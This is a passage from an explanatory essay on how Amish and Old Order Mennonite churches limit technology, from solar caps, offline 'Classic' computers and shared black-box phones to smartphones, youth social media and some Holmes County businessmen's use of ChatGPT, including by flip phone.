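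So a church can still control its members' appliances after the grid ban stops limiting them in practice, but the work becomes harder. Anyone driving past a farm can see a power line running to the house, but not a microwave inside it or what the solar panels on the barn are powering. The church also has to discuss dishwashers, air conditioners and ice-cream makers one by one, whereas a single rule about power lines used to exclude most of them.

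Some congregations have a simpler rule, which limits how much solar power a home may have. Norman Yoder, one of Wellspring's Amish owners, said that without such a cap there are "very few limits, if you can afford it". A cap makes electricity scarce again, as the grid ban once did. It applies equally to rich and poor families, and neighbours can check it by counting the panels. But appliances keep becoming more efficient, so the same panels will run more each year. An LED, for example, gives the same light as an old-fashioned bulb for about a sixth of the power. A church that wants its cap to keep working will therefore have to lower it when members already own the panels.

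## Computers and mobile phones: redesigned devices and weakening enforcement

A cap on solar panels can keep an air conditioner out of an Amish house, but not a mobile phone, which uses so little electricity that one car battery can recharge it dozens of times. Churches that object to what phones and computers do therefore have to regulate the devices themselves. Plain business people have made this easier by designing computers and telephones without the functions their churches dislike. Rules against ordinary mobile phones have been much less effective, at least in the large settlements of Lancaster County and northern Indiana, where many members own one and church leaders often cannot tell who does.

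### The Classic word processor

Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite, rebuilds woodworking machinery near Ephrata, in Lancaster County. Since 2004 he has also sold the Classic, a computer for Plain businesses that originally cost $800. He explained its design in *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (The Inquirer, January 2026). He had begun by meeting a few business owners to find out what they needed. "Probably made a mistake," he said, "we never asked the church for permission."

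The Classic runs on Linux, a free operating system, because Hoover wanted to avoid Windows and Mac. It comes with LibreOffice (a free word processor and spreadsheet), drawing and computer-aided design programs, and a trip planner. Hoover's company developed its own accounting software, with invoicing and stock control, because nearly all the commercial programs connected to the internet.

Its advertising has emphasized what it lacks. An early advertisement that Ems quotes promised "no modem, no phone port or internet connection, no outside programs", as well as no sound, photographs or games. According to Michigan Public, another firm that fits out computers for Amish customers similarly advertised "no Internet, no video, no music."

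A computer with no connection can't bring in the outside values that the churches had objected to in broadcasting. Without games or music, people have little reason to keep using it once the invoices are done. Because it can't run outside programs, it can't take on new uses after a church has accepted it. Hoover wanted every unit to be exactly alike, as the old word processors were, and said that fifty home computers would have fifty different systems on them. A minister who has seen one Classic knows what the others in his district can do. Hoover was also thinking of his children, who with an ordinary computer would "find ways of doing things with it that I have no idea of".

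The Classic is a computer by any ordinary definition, but calling it a "word processor" probably helped it gain acceptance, because the term sounds like a better typewriter and many churches already allowed typewriters in shops.

Hoover guesses that he sells about 400 a year and that "a few thousand" are in use. At that rate, he would have sold 8,000 in twenty years, so he probably sold fewer at first, or many of his sales have been replacements.

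When Hoover first showed the Classic at an annual trade show for Plain businesses, people lined up to see it. Some communities then banned it for coming too close to the computer world, a decision he says he understands perfectly. More often, he said, a community accepted the Classic, grew dissatisfied because he would not allow more programs, made its own version and "eventually drifted into the internet world". The Wenger Mennonites had similarly predicted that rubber tyres would lead to cars. Hoover has a commercial reason to blame other people's machines, and some of his critics think his own contributed to the drift. Nobody can say whether these communities would have stayed offline without the Classic, since their customers and suppliers were moving online anyway.

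The steps after the Classic are small, so a church that has accepted one can easily see the next as a minor change. Nolt describes an Amish-owned company that builds computers with fast processors and an email connection, but no web access, sound or video. eMyPeople's *Who Are We?* describes a Pennsylvania firm, started in 2000 as one man's hobby, that sells email-only accounts and filtered internet mainly to conservative Anabaptists. Nolt adds that businesses in some of the more progressive Amish communities have the internet itself, with a filter and an outside party who monitors its use, which they use to look up suppliers' web pages or schedule shipments.

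### A telephone too big for a pocket

During her fieldwork, an Amish business owner whom Ems calls Joe showed her a prototype of a device his settlement was arguing about. It was an ordinary landline telephone attached to a black box that connected it to the mobile network. Both sat in a plywood case and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. About 100 construction crews left the settlement every day and needed to make calls while away. Many members had bought mobile phones, and several ministers wanted them to stop because they feared that private text messages would make affairs easier and that smartphones would tempt people to look at pornography.

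The black-box phone lets a crew make calls but cannot send texts or open a web page. The crew shares it, and a man who uses it has to talk in front of his workmates. Amish America's *The Amish "Black Box" Phone* points out that its bulk lets everyone see who is using it and for how long. Powering it from the van also ties it to the working day, though it can run on a separate battery instead. Most of these features copy the community phone at the end of a farm lane, which is also shared, inconvenient and in plain view.

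The ministers in Joe's settlement hoped that the device would replace mobile phones, but did not yet know whether it would. Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania that had agreed to accept a similar box, from companies such as Verizon and AT&T, and where the members who owned mobile phones had apparently given them up. He thinks it significant that these districts considered telephones and the internet separately and judged each on its merits.

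He gives no figures, but this is the clearest case of Amish churches withdrawing a mobile device that members already relied on. When bishops in Lancaster County tried in the 1960s to remove farm equipment that some districts had used for ten years, the church divided. But the mobile phone owners regained most of their phones' usefulness in another form, which probably made them easier to persuade.

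The substitute has drawbacks. Nolt's districts conceded that people might bring a conventional telephone into the house more easily, as one Holmes County family did each morning before a birth. The box has also gained functions. An advertisement in the Lancaster County Business Directory, which Amish America reproduces, offers a version that handles faxes and prints email. Printing email is much more limited than browsing the web, but a church that approved a telephone now has to decide about email too.

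### Email on paper

Daniel, a furniture maker in Ems's study, used neither email nor the internet, but his mostly non-Amish customers had gradually moved all their ordering online. He found a service called PcFreeMail in *The Plain Communities Business Exchange*, a monthly business paper for Plain readers. The service lets people exchange email through a fax machine or a word processor. Daniel's customers send their orders as ordinary emails, and the fax machine in his office prints them.

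This is slow, and Ems thinks the slowness is deliberate. Because the emails arrive on paper, Daniel also cannot click on a link in an order and still be browsing the web half an hour later. The orders all arrive in one room, where anyone in the office can read them.

Ems treats the *Exchange* as a rough guide to what Plain businesses may use. The *Exchange* is unlikely to print advertisements for cars or televisions, but it carries many for offline word processors and "plain" mobile phones that cannot text or go online. Readers may take an advertisement in it as a sign that a device is acceptable, though no church has appointed the paper to decide this.

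Arrangements of this kind depend on equipment that other people are abandoning. The owner of a hardware store and machine shop in southern Indiana told Ems that his suppliers no longer printed catalogues. He looked up older parts in an old catalogue and asked the suppliers about newer ones by fax, which he can do only as long as they keep a fax machine. Plain families in Maryland had the same trouble when the telephone companies removed the pay phones. PcFreeMail postpones the problem by converting between fax and email. Some Amish people now reach a chatbot in a similarly indirect way.

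### What Ems found in Indiana

Ems's 2014 article covers five Amish business owners in northern Indiana. One of them, her sponsor, introduced her to the other four. She interviewed each of those four once, for between half an hour and two hours, and spent about ten hours with the sponsor. By 2014 she had interviewed 34 business and church leaders in two Indiana settlements, as she reports in *Critical Making*, and studied the advertisements in the *Exchange*. This research became her book *Virtually Amish* (2022). Ems now puts the number of interviews at about 30, while Nolt (2023), reviewing the book, counts 35. White (2023), also reviewing it, regrets that it includes no women's voices and would have liked to hear from younger people.

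Four of the first five men had mobile phones while churches in the settlement were still debating them. They said a phone should be strictly a tool for work. Leon, the bishop with the furniture shop, told Ems that his church would have no problem with a plain phone used only for business. He called a smartphone with a camera and the internet "more of a toy and less of a tool for work", and said the church's answer to that would be "no way".

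In practice the men did not keep work and home so far apart. Ems's sponsor used his phone to run his businesses, but also to discuss evening plans with his wife and ask whether he should bring home ice. In another man's home, Ems noticed a car battery with a phone charger on top, on the bedroom floor next to the bed and about five feet from the baby's crib. She does not say that this man's church forbade the phone. She was struck by how close it was to the most private part of the house, when most Old Order churches had kept telephones outdoors. She could not tell whether the practice was widespread.

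Elsewhere she repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones in clear breach of their churches' rules. Noah, the minister with a smartphone and a Facebook account, was 57 and described himself as a "technology buff". He tried to follow what he called the three Cs: conviction, which meant setting the right example; confession, which meant asking others to hold him accountable; and contrition, which meant owning up to mistakes. These are recognisably Amish ideas, but Noah applies them on his own initiative. He chooses whom to tell about his phone and when, whereas at a council meeting the ministers ask every member whether they agree with the Ordnung.

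### The loss of $200,000

Noah is probably the man Ems earlier called Amos, whose business lost $200,000 by underpricing its goods. She tells the story twice, once about Amos's shop and once about Noah's construction company, and says she altered details to protect the people she interviewed. If so, several of her most striking examples come from one unusually inventive person.

The business had no stock system. As it grew, the owners lost track of what their inventory was worth and could not adjust prices when costs changed. An offline computer with sales software solved this, and the 2014 article more or less ends the story there. *Critical Making* describes what happened next. The owners considered bringing in a non-Amish majority partner. Nolt explains that a company with such a partner can operate well outside the Ordnung because its Amish partners have given up control. The plan fell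 through. Noah felt that he could not take the lead because he was a minister, so his partner Dan, who was not a minister, began buying computers and software, this time with an internet connection.

Dan's father, a bishop, also worked at the company. He surprised the partners by telling them, "we can't keep going like this." So they gave all the computers, on a handshake, to one of their vendors, a man with a Mennonite background. The machines stayed on the employees' desks. In theory the vendor could take them at any time, but Noah didn't expect him to, because the vendor wanted the company to do well.

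Noah defended the arrangement by comparing it to cars, which Amish people may use but not own. The comparison is weak because a hired car comes with a driver, while an employee could go online on the vendor's computers at any moment without asking anyone. The company followed the rule about ownership, but its computers had almost none of the inconvenience of a hired car.

Ems is more sympathetic. Noah told her that he found the arrangement a little silly and felt guilty about using the computers. She asked whether the guilt might be the purpose, since it would remind him of his values every day, and he agreed that this was possible. It may be true, but his agreement is weak evidence because she suggested the idea.

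The $200,000 loss also explains only why the company needed an offline computer. The company had to know what it had in stock and what to charge, and the offline computer met that need. It added the internet connection later to help manage further growth. A church that allows a computer because of such a loss may therefore find a few years later that the owners want technology the loss didn't justify.

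### Why phones are harder to regulate than cars

Amish builders began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, on new housing developments that had no landlines yet. Their churches already allowed telephones for business under certain conditions, "and so cell phones kind of became 'okay 2.0'", as one Amish man told Nolt. Nolt thinks much of the Amish world would gradually have accepted mobile phones if they had remained just telephones. But manufacturers added texting and cameras and then, after 2007, fast internet access. Many churches already had a firm taboo against the internet, which they associated with television and films, but their members could now use it on their phones.

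A church could control the use of a landline by deciding where to put it. Amish rules are stricter at home than on distant building sites. This works for a table saw because the saw stays on the site, but a builder takes his phone home. Religion Watch's *Amish, Hasidic Jews wrestle with taming or disdaining Internet* (2017), which summarises a New York Times report, says that most Amish people still draw a clear line between what they may use at work and at home, but that portable phones are blurring it.

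Sorting devices by purpose fails for a similar reason. Compressed air suited Amish workshops because it could run a drill but not a television. But a member who has a good reason to own a smartphone for customers' calls can also watch films on it.

A smartphone is also easy to hide. When the Lancaster New Era interviewed Amish people around the county in 2007, many admitted to owning mobile phones and using them regularly. The bishops strongly disapproved but did not know who had them, according to Peaceful Societies (2007). Amish America's *Here comes Bishop Yoder…call me back later!* quotes a spokesman for the bishops, who complained that "some of our people don't respect church authority the way they should".

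Hidden use makes a rule harder to revise as well as harder to enforce. Noah told Ems that about twenty years earlier, when he still farmed, he had been the first in his area to put a gasoline engine on a corn picker. He picked his own corn and his brother-in-law's, and both men got into trouble. "The next year, everyone had an engine hooked to their corn picker." Noah had broken the rule in an open field, so the neighbours could see what the engine did and the church had to respond. When a man keeps a smartphone hidden in a drawer, his church neither disciplines him nor learns whether the phone did any harm.

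Harm from phones is also often slow to appear. The Lancaster church learned of the quarrel on the party line because the woman being discussed was listening, and families learned of credit card debts when they had to help pay them. But a church may not hear about a member's use of pornography for years, if ever.

An Amish businessman who had given up his own mobile phone made a related argument to young people and their parents in Lancaster County in 2014. Nolt, who had the man's notes, reports that many of the young people and a good number of the parents had phones. The speaker conceded that nothing on the internet was new to human beings, but said that a person could now carry all of it in a pocket and look at it anonymously. He said he could easily tell his listeners to keep the Lord in their hearts and make good choices, but he did not believe that people reliably make good choices alone.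 He thought they need others to see what they are doing and advise them. In what appears to be the same talk, posted as Amish America's *Amish Youth Talk*, he noted that the government had once set standards for radio and television, whereas on the internet "you can do nearly as you please."

Some churches allow the internet where others can see it. A commenter on Amish America who signs as "Yoder in Ohio" belongs to a Holmes County group that forbids smartphones but permits computers at work and in the library. The commenter's employer filters the internet strictly, and at the library other people, often Amish, usually sit in the next seats. Ems's informants in Indiana also thought it acceptable to go online at a library but not on a mobile device at home.

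Exposing private use takes harsher methods. Religion Watch describes Hasidic Jewish groups that have given children questionnaires to report their parents' internet use, and parents who break the rules can face expulsion. Even this may not work everywhere, since "Yoder in Ohio" had met two Hasidic men who owned smartphones.

In 2014, Ems suggested instead that rules about the physical device work well enough for technologies with few functions, but that smartphones may require more teaching and more good examples from other members. Telephone companies tried a similar approach with the party line, but Amish leaders in Lancaster County did not rely on it at the time.

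### A phase or a fatal error

Ems mostly interviewed established men. Amish teenagers are the subject of "Amish Youth and Social Media: A Phase or a Fatal Error?", a 2017 article in the *Mennonite Quarterly Review* by Charles Jantzi, a psychologist at Messiah College in Pennsylvania. Many of these teenagers had smartphones by the mid-2010s, especially in the large settlements of Pennsylvania, Ohio and Indiana. Roth (2017), the journal's editor, explains in *In This Issue* that Jantzi drew on research into how electronic media shape behaviour and on Facebook's growing popularity among Amish youth. Jantzi suggested that social media might differ in kind from the technologies the Amish had tamed before. David Weaver-Zercher, a historian at Messiah, writes in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* that Jantzi leaned towards answering "fatal error".

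Jantzi is concerned about Gelassenheit, the ideal of putting oneself last. A social media account displays its owner's name and face and counts their followers. He later said that Instagram, which had replaced Facebook among young Amish people, "places a great deal of emphasis on the person", and that he found it hard to imagine it wasn't "chipping away" at Amish values. Amish America's *Amish & Social Media*, which quotes him, reports that many young Amish people had nearly three times as many followers on Instagram as friends on Facebook. They posted selfies, beach trips, newly planted fields and cabinets they had made, often with a Bible verse. Some younger Plain women sold cosmetics and diet supplements on Instagram. One Amish woman in Holmes County worked for a company that helps its top salespeople lease a Mercedes, but she designed a buggy with the company's name on it instead. Amish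 America considers her an outlier.

In 2011, however, Nolt observed that many Lancaster teenagers on Facebook were friends only with other Amish teenagers, so that it served as "an insulating social network" (quoted in Amish America's *Amish youth on Facebook*). That makes outside influence less worrying, but teenagers can show off just as well to an Amish audience. Many of these users are also unbaptised and have broken no vow. The church expects them to give up their phones when they join, as earlier generations gave up cars and radios. Richard Stevick, who studies Amish adolescence, calls today's version of Rumspringa, the years of relative freedom before baptism, an "Electronic Rumspringa". He gave mobile phones one sentence in the first edition of his book. Seven years later he thought smartphones and the internet were by far the biggest change in Amish youth culture, and he said in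 Amish America's *Rich Stevick on Growing Up Amish* that he hoped to live long enough to see how they would affect that generation's values.

Ems is much more hopeful. In a conference paper summarising part of her book, Ems (2021) argues that Amish businesses earn money in a digital economy while keeping their moral independence, and that their decisions about technology create a "social and cultural sanctuary". White describes the book's central image as a switch that a community closes to shut out unwanted information and opens when a technology would help members make a living. Devices like the black-box phone fit this image well because someone has decided in advance what will get through.

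Ems also says that these decisions put the Amish beyond the power of companies that collect people's data in order to influence them. That is at least roughly true of Daniel, who reads his email on paper, but not of Noah, whose Facebook account gives the company data just as anyone else's does.

Weaver-Zercher thinks Ems is too generous when she describes discreet phone use as a way of showing respect for Amish tradition. He compares this to being told that his son respects his values because "he only violates my rules when I'm not looking". He sees an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but do little about them unless someone forces the issue, and business owners keep theirs out of the way. An Amish friend of a friend had texted about his own texting, "It's going to be the end of Amish life," but Weaver-Zercher still expects most Amish groups to come to terms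 with smartphones eventually.

Jantzi and Ems disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they studied different people. Most of Ems's informants had grown up, joined the church and built businesses before smartphones existed, and they may well be able to use one with restraint. Jantzi wrote about people who had Instagram before they had made any promise to the church, so Ems's evidence from men like Noah can't show how those teenagers will use smartphones at 57.

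Women are largely missing from both accounts. The communication scholar Rivka Neriya-Ben Shahar used interviews, observation and a survey to study Old Order Amish women for *Mobile internet is worse than the internet; it can destroy our community* (2019), and found that most of them did not use mobile phones at all. They rejected smartphones as impure and as a distraction from family and friends. Lizzie, an Amish woman whose husband said he needed such devices for business, also complained at dinner that "people are treating those phones like they are gods," according to Peaceful Societies (2017). The businessmen who told Ems about the benefits of phones may therefore see them differently from their wives. The argument also leaves out whole affiliations. Nolt mentions Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York who will not speak into a telephone themselves and ask neighbours to call for them.

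In his review of *Virtually Amish*, Nolt proposes making the study longitudinal by returning to the same communities over a period of years. He notes that Ems's informants were worried about the future. Such a study could also test Jantzi's prediction. The Lancaster teenagers who were on Facebook in 2011 are now around thirty, and many must be raising children in the church. A researcher could ask whether they still use social media and how they differ from members of the same age who never used it. The comparison would need to allow for the possibility that the teenagers who opened accounts were less conservative to begin with.

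The longest series of figures so far is a count of congregations. Northern Indiana had 114 Amish church districts in 2002 and 231 in 2024, according to Amish America's *When An Amish Church Divides*. Mobile phones became common there during those years, so they evidently didn't stop the churches from growing. But Jantzi's warning was about values, and a settlement can double in size while its members become more like their neighbours. In their 2024 introduction to the *Symposium Review* of Ems's book, Argo, Raber and Stoll were still asking whether digital technology would speed up assimilation.

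### Lancaster County in 2026

The most recent report is from Hoover, who told The Inquirer, "In Lancaster County, the Amish found loopholes, ways to have their cellphones, smartphones." He said Amish leaders were working on the problem and that he was fairly sure there would be "a big split". The newspaper also describes a wave of secret internet use that threatens to divide his Amish customers formally. Hoover is a Mennonite and is not part of the leaders' discussions, but he has sold computers to Amish customers for more than twenty years.

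A commenter called "Yoder in Ohio" described a similar strain in Holmes County. The commenter thought most districts there had not allowed smartphones, but some people had bought them anyway, and others used versions that a dealer had supposedly modified for the Amish. The commenter said that few things in their lifetime had caused so much struggle in the churches.

Lancaster's leaders lost about a fifth of their members when they enforced a ban on telephones in 1910. But a telephone then needed a wire to the house, so the ministers knew whom to visit and could see whether a family had complied. If today's leaders tell members to put away their smartphones, they will mostly have to rely on members to say whether they have complied.

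## Generative AI in Holmes County, Ohio

Some Amish business owners in the settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, now use ChatGPT for work. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in 2022, answers questions and writes text on request. Church members who have given up smartphones can still use it on an office computer or, since December 2024, by calling it from an ordinary telephone. Most of the evidence comes from an article that the journalist Erik German wrote for New York Magazine in May 2026, reposted as QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026). Erik Wesner, who runs the site Amish America, discusses the article in Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*.

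### One family's paperwork

German visited Daniel Wengerd, who is both a minister in an Old Order church and chief executive of Flextur, a metalworking company in Dalton, Ohio. *This Amish company embraced robots—then made an even bolder bet* (German, 2025) had profiled the company in Fortune a year earlier. Flextur made horse-drawn ploughs and other farm machinery for forty years under the name Pioneer Equipment. It now has 55 employees and several welding robots, makes steel parts for aerospace and oil companies, and had sales of $12.6 million in 2024, so a chatbot was a fairly small addition.

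Daniel's cousin Ian Wengerd owns another metal-fabrication company, with about 30 workers, and began testing ChatGPT soon after it came out. Harrison Dupré reports in *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT* that the men German met use chatbots to write emails, draft contracts and create spreadsheets. Wesner adds that the men have also used chatbots to review contracts and track production figures. None of the men has a smartphone. They go online almost entirely at work, through filters that Christian companies provide.

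Ian told German that if he had to do business with only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." His company takes on state and federal work, so he may well be right. But his argument supports email and the internet, which his business needed before chatbots existed. It doesn't show what he would lose if his church let him keep those and refused ChatGPT.

Daniel had ChatGPT help him write a Valentine's note to his wife, Mary Ellen, and made a couple of changes to it. She found it so eloquent that she asked whether he had written it, and the family was still teasing him about it weeks later. She told German that she knew "the intent was right". The note was harmless, but it is hard to call ChatGPT a "tool for work" in this case.

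German calls the family "one clan of early adopters". The magazine introduced his article with the broader claim that "some sects are all-in on ChatGPT", which ponder's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* reproduces. Ethics Alarms' *Amish Integrity?* (2026) renewed the charge of hypocrisy against the Amish in general. All the users Wesner and Harrison Dupré name are men called Wengerd, most of them cousins or brothers. They are good evidence that some Old Order businessmen find chatbots useful, but poor evidence about anyone else, including the women in their own families.

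### Fewer than 2,000 people

The only estimate of how many Amish people in the settlement have tried AI comes from two guesses by Marcus Yoder, a historian at the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center. Yoder told German that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have access to the internet, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. Amish America applies these fractions to a settlement of about 40,000 people:

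40,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2,000

Yoder said "fewer than" both times, so 2,000 is an upper limit. It would be 5 per cent of the settlement and about half a per cent of all Amish people in North America.

The 40,000 is Wesner's round number. Using the Young Center's 2026 count of 38,775 would lower the result slightly, to about 1,940. Both figures include small children and cover a settlement that extends beyond Holmes County, while Yoder was talking about the county.

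Yoder's fractions matter much more, and they are one well-placed observer's impressions rather than survey results. If a quarter of the settlement were online and one in twenty of them had tried AI, the total would be 500. That would include anyone who had asked a chatbot one question and never gone back, so there must be fewer regular users.

The estimate could also be too low. Wesner is unsure whether it allows for young people, some of whom can get smartphones more easily than their parents can. It leaves out anyone who has no internet access but has called ChatGPT by telephone. Some people may also use AI without realising it because, as a commenter on Ethics Alarms pointed out, ordinary office software now includes it. Still, unless Yoder's figures are badly wrong, AI users are only a small minority in Holmes County, even though it is one of the settlements where one would expect to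 find the most of them.

### Calling a chatbot from a flip phone

Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor that wanted to buy an excavating machine and asked him to research it. His church bans smartphones, so he carries a Sunbeam F1 Pro, a flip phone marketed as a "rugged dumb phone". With no computer at hand, he used it to call 1-800-CHATGPT. He recommended the service to German, calling it "pretty neat".

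OpenAI opened this phone line on 18 December 2024 and at first gave callers fifteen free minutes, according to Axios' *Now you can ring up ChatGPT, too* (2024). The caller asks a question aloud, software on OpenAI's computers generates a reply, and an artificial voice speaks it. OpenAI now gives callers in the United States and Canada thirty free minutes a month without an account, according to its help page *1-800-ChatGPT*. The number also works from a landline, according to TechRadar's *You can now message ChatGPT on WhatsApp*, so a family could call it from a telephone shanty at the end of a farm lane.

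Lewis followed his church's rule. A ban on smartphones also keeps out the apps and web browsers that run on them. A flip phone is acceptable because its owner mainly uses it to talk, and Lewis only talked. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's computers, which his church has no control over, and his phone needed no new function to reach it.

The Classic, Allen Hoover's offline computer, does not have this weakness, because it cannot take on new uses after a church has approved it. A telephone's uses depend on who or what answers the call. When Amish churches made their telephone rules, callers reached a person or, later, a recording. OpenAI's phone service now lets them reach an AI, with no change to the telephones in Holmes County. OpenAI has since doubled the free minutes and expects to keep improving the service.

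An Amish man without a computer could always call an English acquaintance to look something up. But the acquaintance would know who was calling, might ask why he wanted to know, and would probably lose patience after the third call in a day, so the churches never had to write a rule about how often members could do this. A member can call a chatbot at any hour, without putting the question to someone who knows his family.

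Churches have better control over chatbots on computers. Compass Foundation, a company that Mennonite businessmen founded in 2014, sells Plain customers an internet filter called DrawBridge. In one version, a box between the modem and the rest of an office's network sorts web pages into categories and blocks a page or hides parts of it. Some churches agree on a single level of internet access for all their members, and DrawBridge can apply the same settings to many devices. A church that decided against chatbots could presumably have them blocked on all those devices at once. But a call from a flip phone goes over the mobile network and bypasses the filter, so the church would have to rely on members to obey a rule against dialing the number.

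A shared telephone would make the habit easier to notice, though callers might not log toll-free calls, since these add nothing to the bill. OpenAI links conversations to the telephone number, so families who share a telephone may also have to share its thirty minutes.

Thirty minutes a month is not much, and few Amish people may know about the line. A reader named Mary, who said she was Amish, commented on Wesner's article that it was "unheard of for me". But the line weakens one of the limits the Wengerds value. John Wengerd, Lewis's 19-year-old brother, sells chickens and manages property. He told German that he can't lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot questions, so "the times when I'm vulnerable it's not at my fingertips." At home he rides a horse or feeds chickens instead. If he keeps a telephone like his brother's by the bed, he could talk to ChatGPT for half an hour, though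 only once a month.

### What the churches have decided

As a minister, Daniel took part in his congregation's decisions about technology. The congregation refused smartphones and social media, and allowed e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. The decisions he listed to German did not include one about AI. His use of ChatGPT seems to fall under the permission for filtered internet, so, like the man with the chainsaw, he has broken no rule. "We're not just opening the door to anything," Daniel said. Wesner treats AI as a technology that Amish people still have to decide about.

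The congregation may be waiting to see what happens, or it may not have thought about chatbots. Its silence is not approval in either case, and the ministers could still raise the subject at a later council meeting. Daniel would be among those who agree on a proposal before that meeting. He knows more about chatbots than most ministers do, and he would have to give up something he uses if the church banned them.

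*Magnifica Humanitas, Artificial Intelligence, and Amish Country*, by the historian Dixie Dillon Lane in Front Porch Republic, points out that the Amish first rejected owning and driving cars in general, which gave them room to decide when they might ride in one. The Wengerds have instead found uses for AI one at a time, so any general rule would have to come later, when their offices may already depend on it.

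Other Plain people have begun to warn about AI. In an undated statement of its beliefs, the software supplier Compass Foundation objects to "forming dependent relationships with artificial intelligence", which it believes diminishes people's spiritual, social and intellectual wholeness. The statement is not a church ruling, and it does not rule out a shop owner using AI for help with an invoice. The company also opposes giving up privacy in exchange for free services, which seems to count against 1-800-CHATGPT, since OpenAI stores calls for a limited time and may review them.

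Less traditional Anabaptists have discussed AI more openly. In January 2024, Anabaptist Perspectives, a conservative but not Old Order group, published a conversation about whether AI is really intelligent and what it means for life in the church. In *Five things Friday roundup*, Garber and Garber say they used ChatGPT to make a Muppet version of a family photograph in May 2025 and then, for ethical reasons, spent a year moving away from casual use of AI. They are mainstream Mennonites and made that choice for themselves, whereas an Old Order church would make it for all its members.

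Old Order churches rarely publish their rules, so a district could refuse chatbots without outsiders hearing about it. Members of such a district would also have little reason to talk to a journalist about AI. Published reports are therefore likely to overstate Amish enthusiasm for AI.

### Visiting, advice and learning on the job

Ems concluded from her fieldwork that what a technology can do matters less than what people have to give up for it. Nobody has measured what people in Holmes County give up for chatbots, but German's two articles include some details relevant to three things Amish churches have tried to protect.

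The first is visiting. Lewis might once have put his question about the excavator to another contractor who owned one, and they might have talked about other things too. Losing one such conversation matters little, but people made the same excuse for each telephone call that replaced a visit. Many of the Wengerds' emails replace no visits, because they go to companies that would never have visited anyway. Their business lost more visits when it changed its products, for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Pioneer's customers were traditional Amish and Mennonite farmers, and Daniel told German that "they slept in our home". In 2023, with the market for horse-drawn machinery shrinking, the company stopped making it and turned to customers such as the furniture company La-Z-Boy.

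Advice from parents and ministers seems more at risk. A young man who asks his father about a debt, or a minister about his marriage, also lets someone in the church know he is in trouble. A chatbot may give him a sensible answer, but nobody will check on him the following week. The businessman who spoke to Lancaster County parents in 2014 thought people needed others to see what they were doing, and nobody sees a man asking a machine for advice in private. However, the uses that Wesner and Harrison Dupré describe are nearly all clerical, and John's remark about being vulnerable suggests that he has thought about the risk. The Valentine's note was more personal, but Mary Ellen knew her husband well enough to notice.

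Most of Flextur's Amish employees left school after the eighth grade and learned their trades at work. Larry Weaver, the lead engineer, taught himself computer-aided design there. Emanuel Hershberger, who is 53 and comes to work by buggy, runs a computer-controlled lathe that cost $170,000. At first the company had someone else set up the lathe's programs. Hershberger disliked this and asked for training because he did not want to "halfway or almost know how". Some of the welders knew their work well enough to design modular tables for it, and the tables became a product line and gave the company its new name.

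A chatbot could explain a program to someone like Hershberger, or it could write the program without teaching him anything. Similarly, an Amish manager who has eight years of schooling and speaks a German dialect at home might use a chatbot to learn how a contract works, or he might simply sign what it drafts. The finished contract would look the same in either case, so his employer would have to ask him what the clauses mean to find out whether he understands them.

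## What the cases share, and whether the method works

Outsiders know of no Old Order ruling on chatbots, so that case has no outcome yet. The older cases do.

| Case | What prompted the ruling | Harm feared | Form of the limit | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, Lancaster Amish, about 1910 | A quarrel over gossip on a party line | Gossip, pride, fewer visits | None in the house; shared telephones outdoors came later | About a fifth of members left |
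| Telephone, Lancaster Old Order Mennonites, 1907 | Many members already had one, and the church might split | Worldliness | Lay members may have one, ministers may not | Little control over lay members |
| Cars, same Mennonite church, 1927 | Members bought cars and a new bishop approved | Pride, later the scattering of families | Groffdale side: hired rides, but no owning or driving | The church split in half |
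| Tractors, Groffdale Mennonites | A farm machine that could double as a car | Easy travel, then cars | Steel wheels | Rough rides, damaged roads, lawsuits |
| Public grid, Amish, from 1920 | Unclear; few farms had power lines | Reliance on outsiders, later a flood of appliances | No connection, but home-made power allowed | Converting machines, buying fuel and batteries |
| Business computers, since 2004 | Shops needed accounts and stock control | Internet and entertainment | No connection, fixed programs | Pressure for more functions |
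| Mobile phones, since the 1990s | Building crews needed to make calls | Private messages, pornography | Bulky shared phones; bans on smartphones | Hidden use, possible new splits |
| Chatbots, Holmes County, since 2022 | No known ruling | Dependence, in one supplier's statement | Existing rules on phones and internet | Not yet known |

In most of these cases, members were already using the device when their church ruled on it. The main exception is the ban on connecting to the public grid, which was easy to obey at first but was based mostly on guesswork.

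The harm these communities named also changed. Preachers first attacked cars as a sign of pride and later as a threat to families. It is hard to say whether a limit worked when members came to want something different from it.

### Seven ways to limit a device

Nearly every rule restricts who owns a device, where it is, what powers it, how it is built, how many people share it, or what it is used for, or requires someone else to operate it.

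Limits on ownership have worked best for cars, which come with a driver when hired. The same rule changed almost nothing at the Indiana company that transferred ownership of its computers to a vendor but kept them on its own desks. A ban on owning something has little effect if people can use it without the owner being there.

Rules about location kept the telephone out of many Amish houses because a wire fixed it to one spot. These rules began to fail when telephones became portable, and even a landline can be as close as fifteen yards from the back door.

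The limit on power sources worked as long as home-made power was weak. Home-made power is no longer weak for families who can afford solar panels and lithium batteries, and the limit never affected mobile phones.

Physical design works well for a device with a single, fixed function, and steel wheels are the best example. It works less well when a device gains new functions. Makers of the black-box phone added faxes and printed email, and flip phone users could reach a chatbot once OpenAI opened a telephone line.

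Sharing a device exposes a person's habits to other people, as with a crew's telephone in a van or a computer in a library. But neighbours sharing a party line started the Lancaster quarrel, and families stop sharing once each can afford its own line.

Limits on what a technology may be used for have been the weakest. Car-driving Mennonites were supposed to avoid pleasure trips, and Indiana businessmen called their phones tools for work, but observers couldn't tell a pleasure trip from any other trip, or a work call from any other call.

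A human go-between limits how much people use a technology, because that person may ask questions or lose patience. Hired drivers still limit car travel in this way, but a chatbot reached by telephone does not limit requests for advice.

Jonas Martin's telephone ruling of 1907 fits none of these, because it depended on whether a man held church office. Kraybill and Hurd add that a prospective minister had to remove his telephone before ordination. Since ministers came from the ordinary membership, a lay member who owned a telephone could not be sure of keeping it. The resolution otherwise left the matter to conscience, and if the telephone was wrong, its owners would "bear the guilt".

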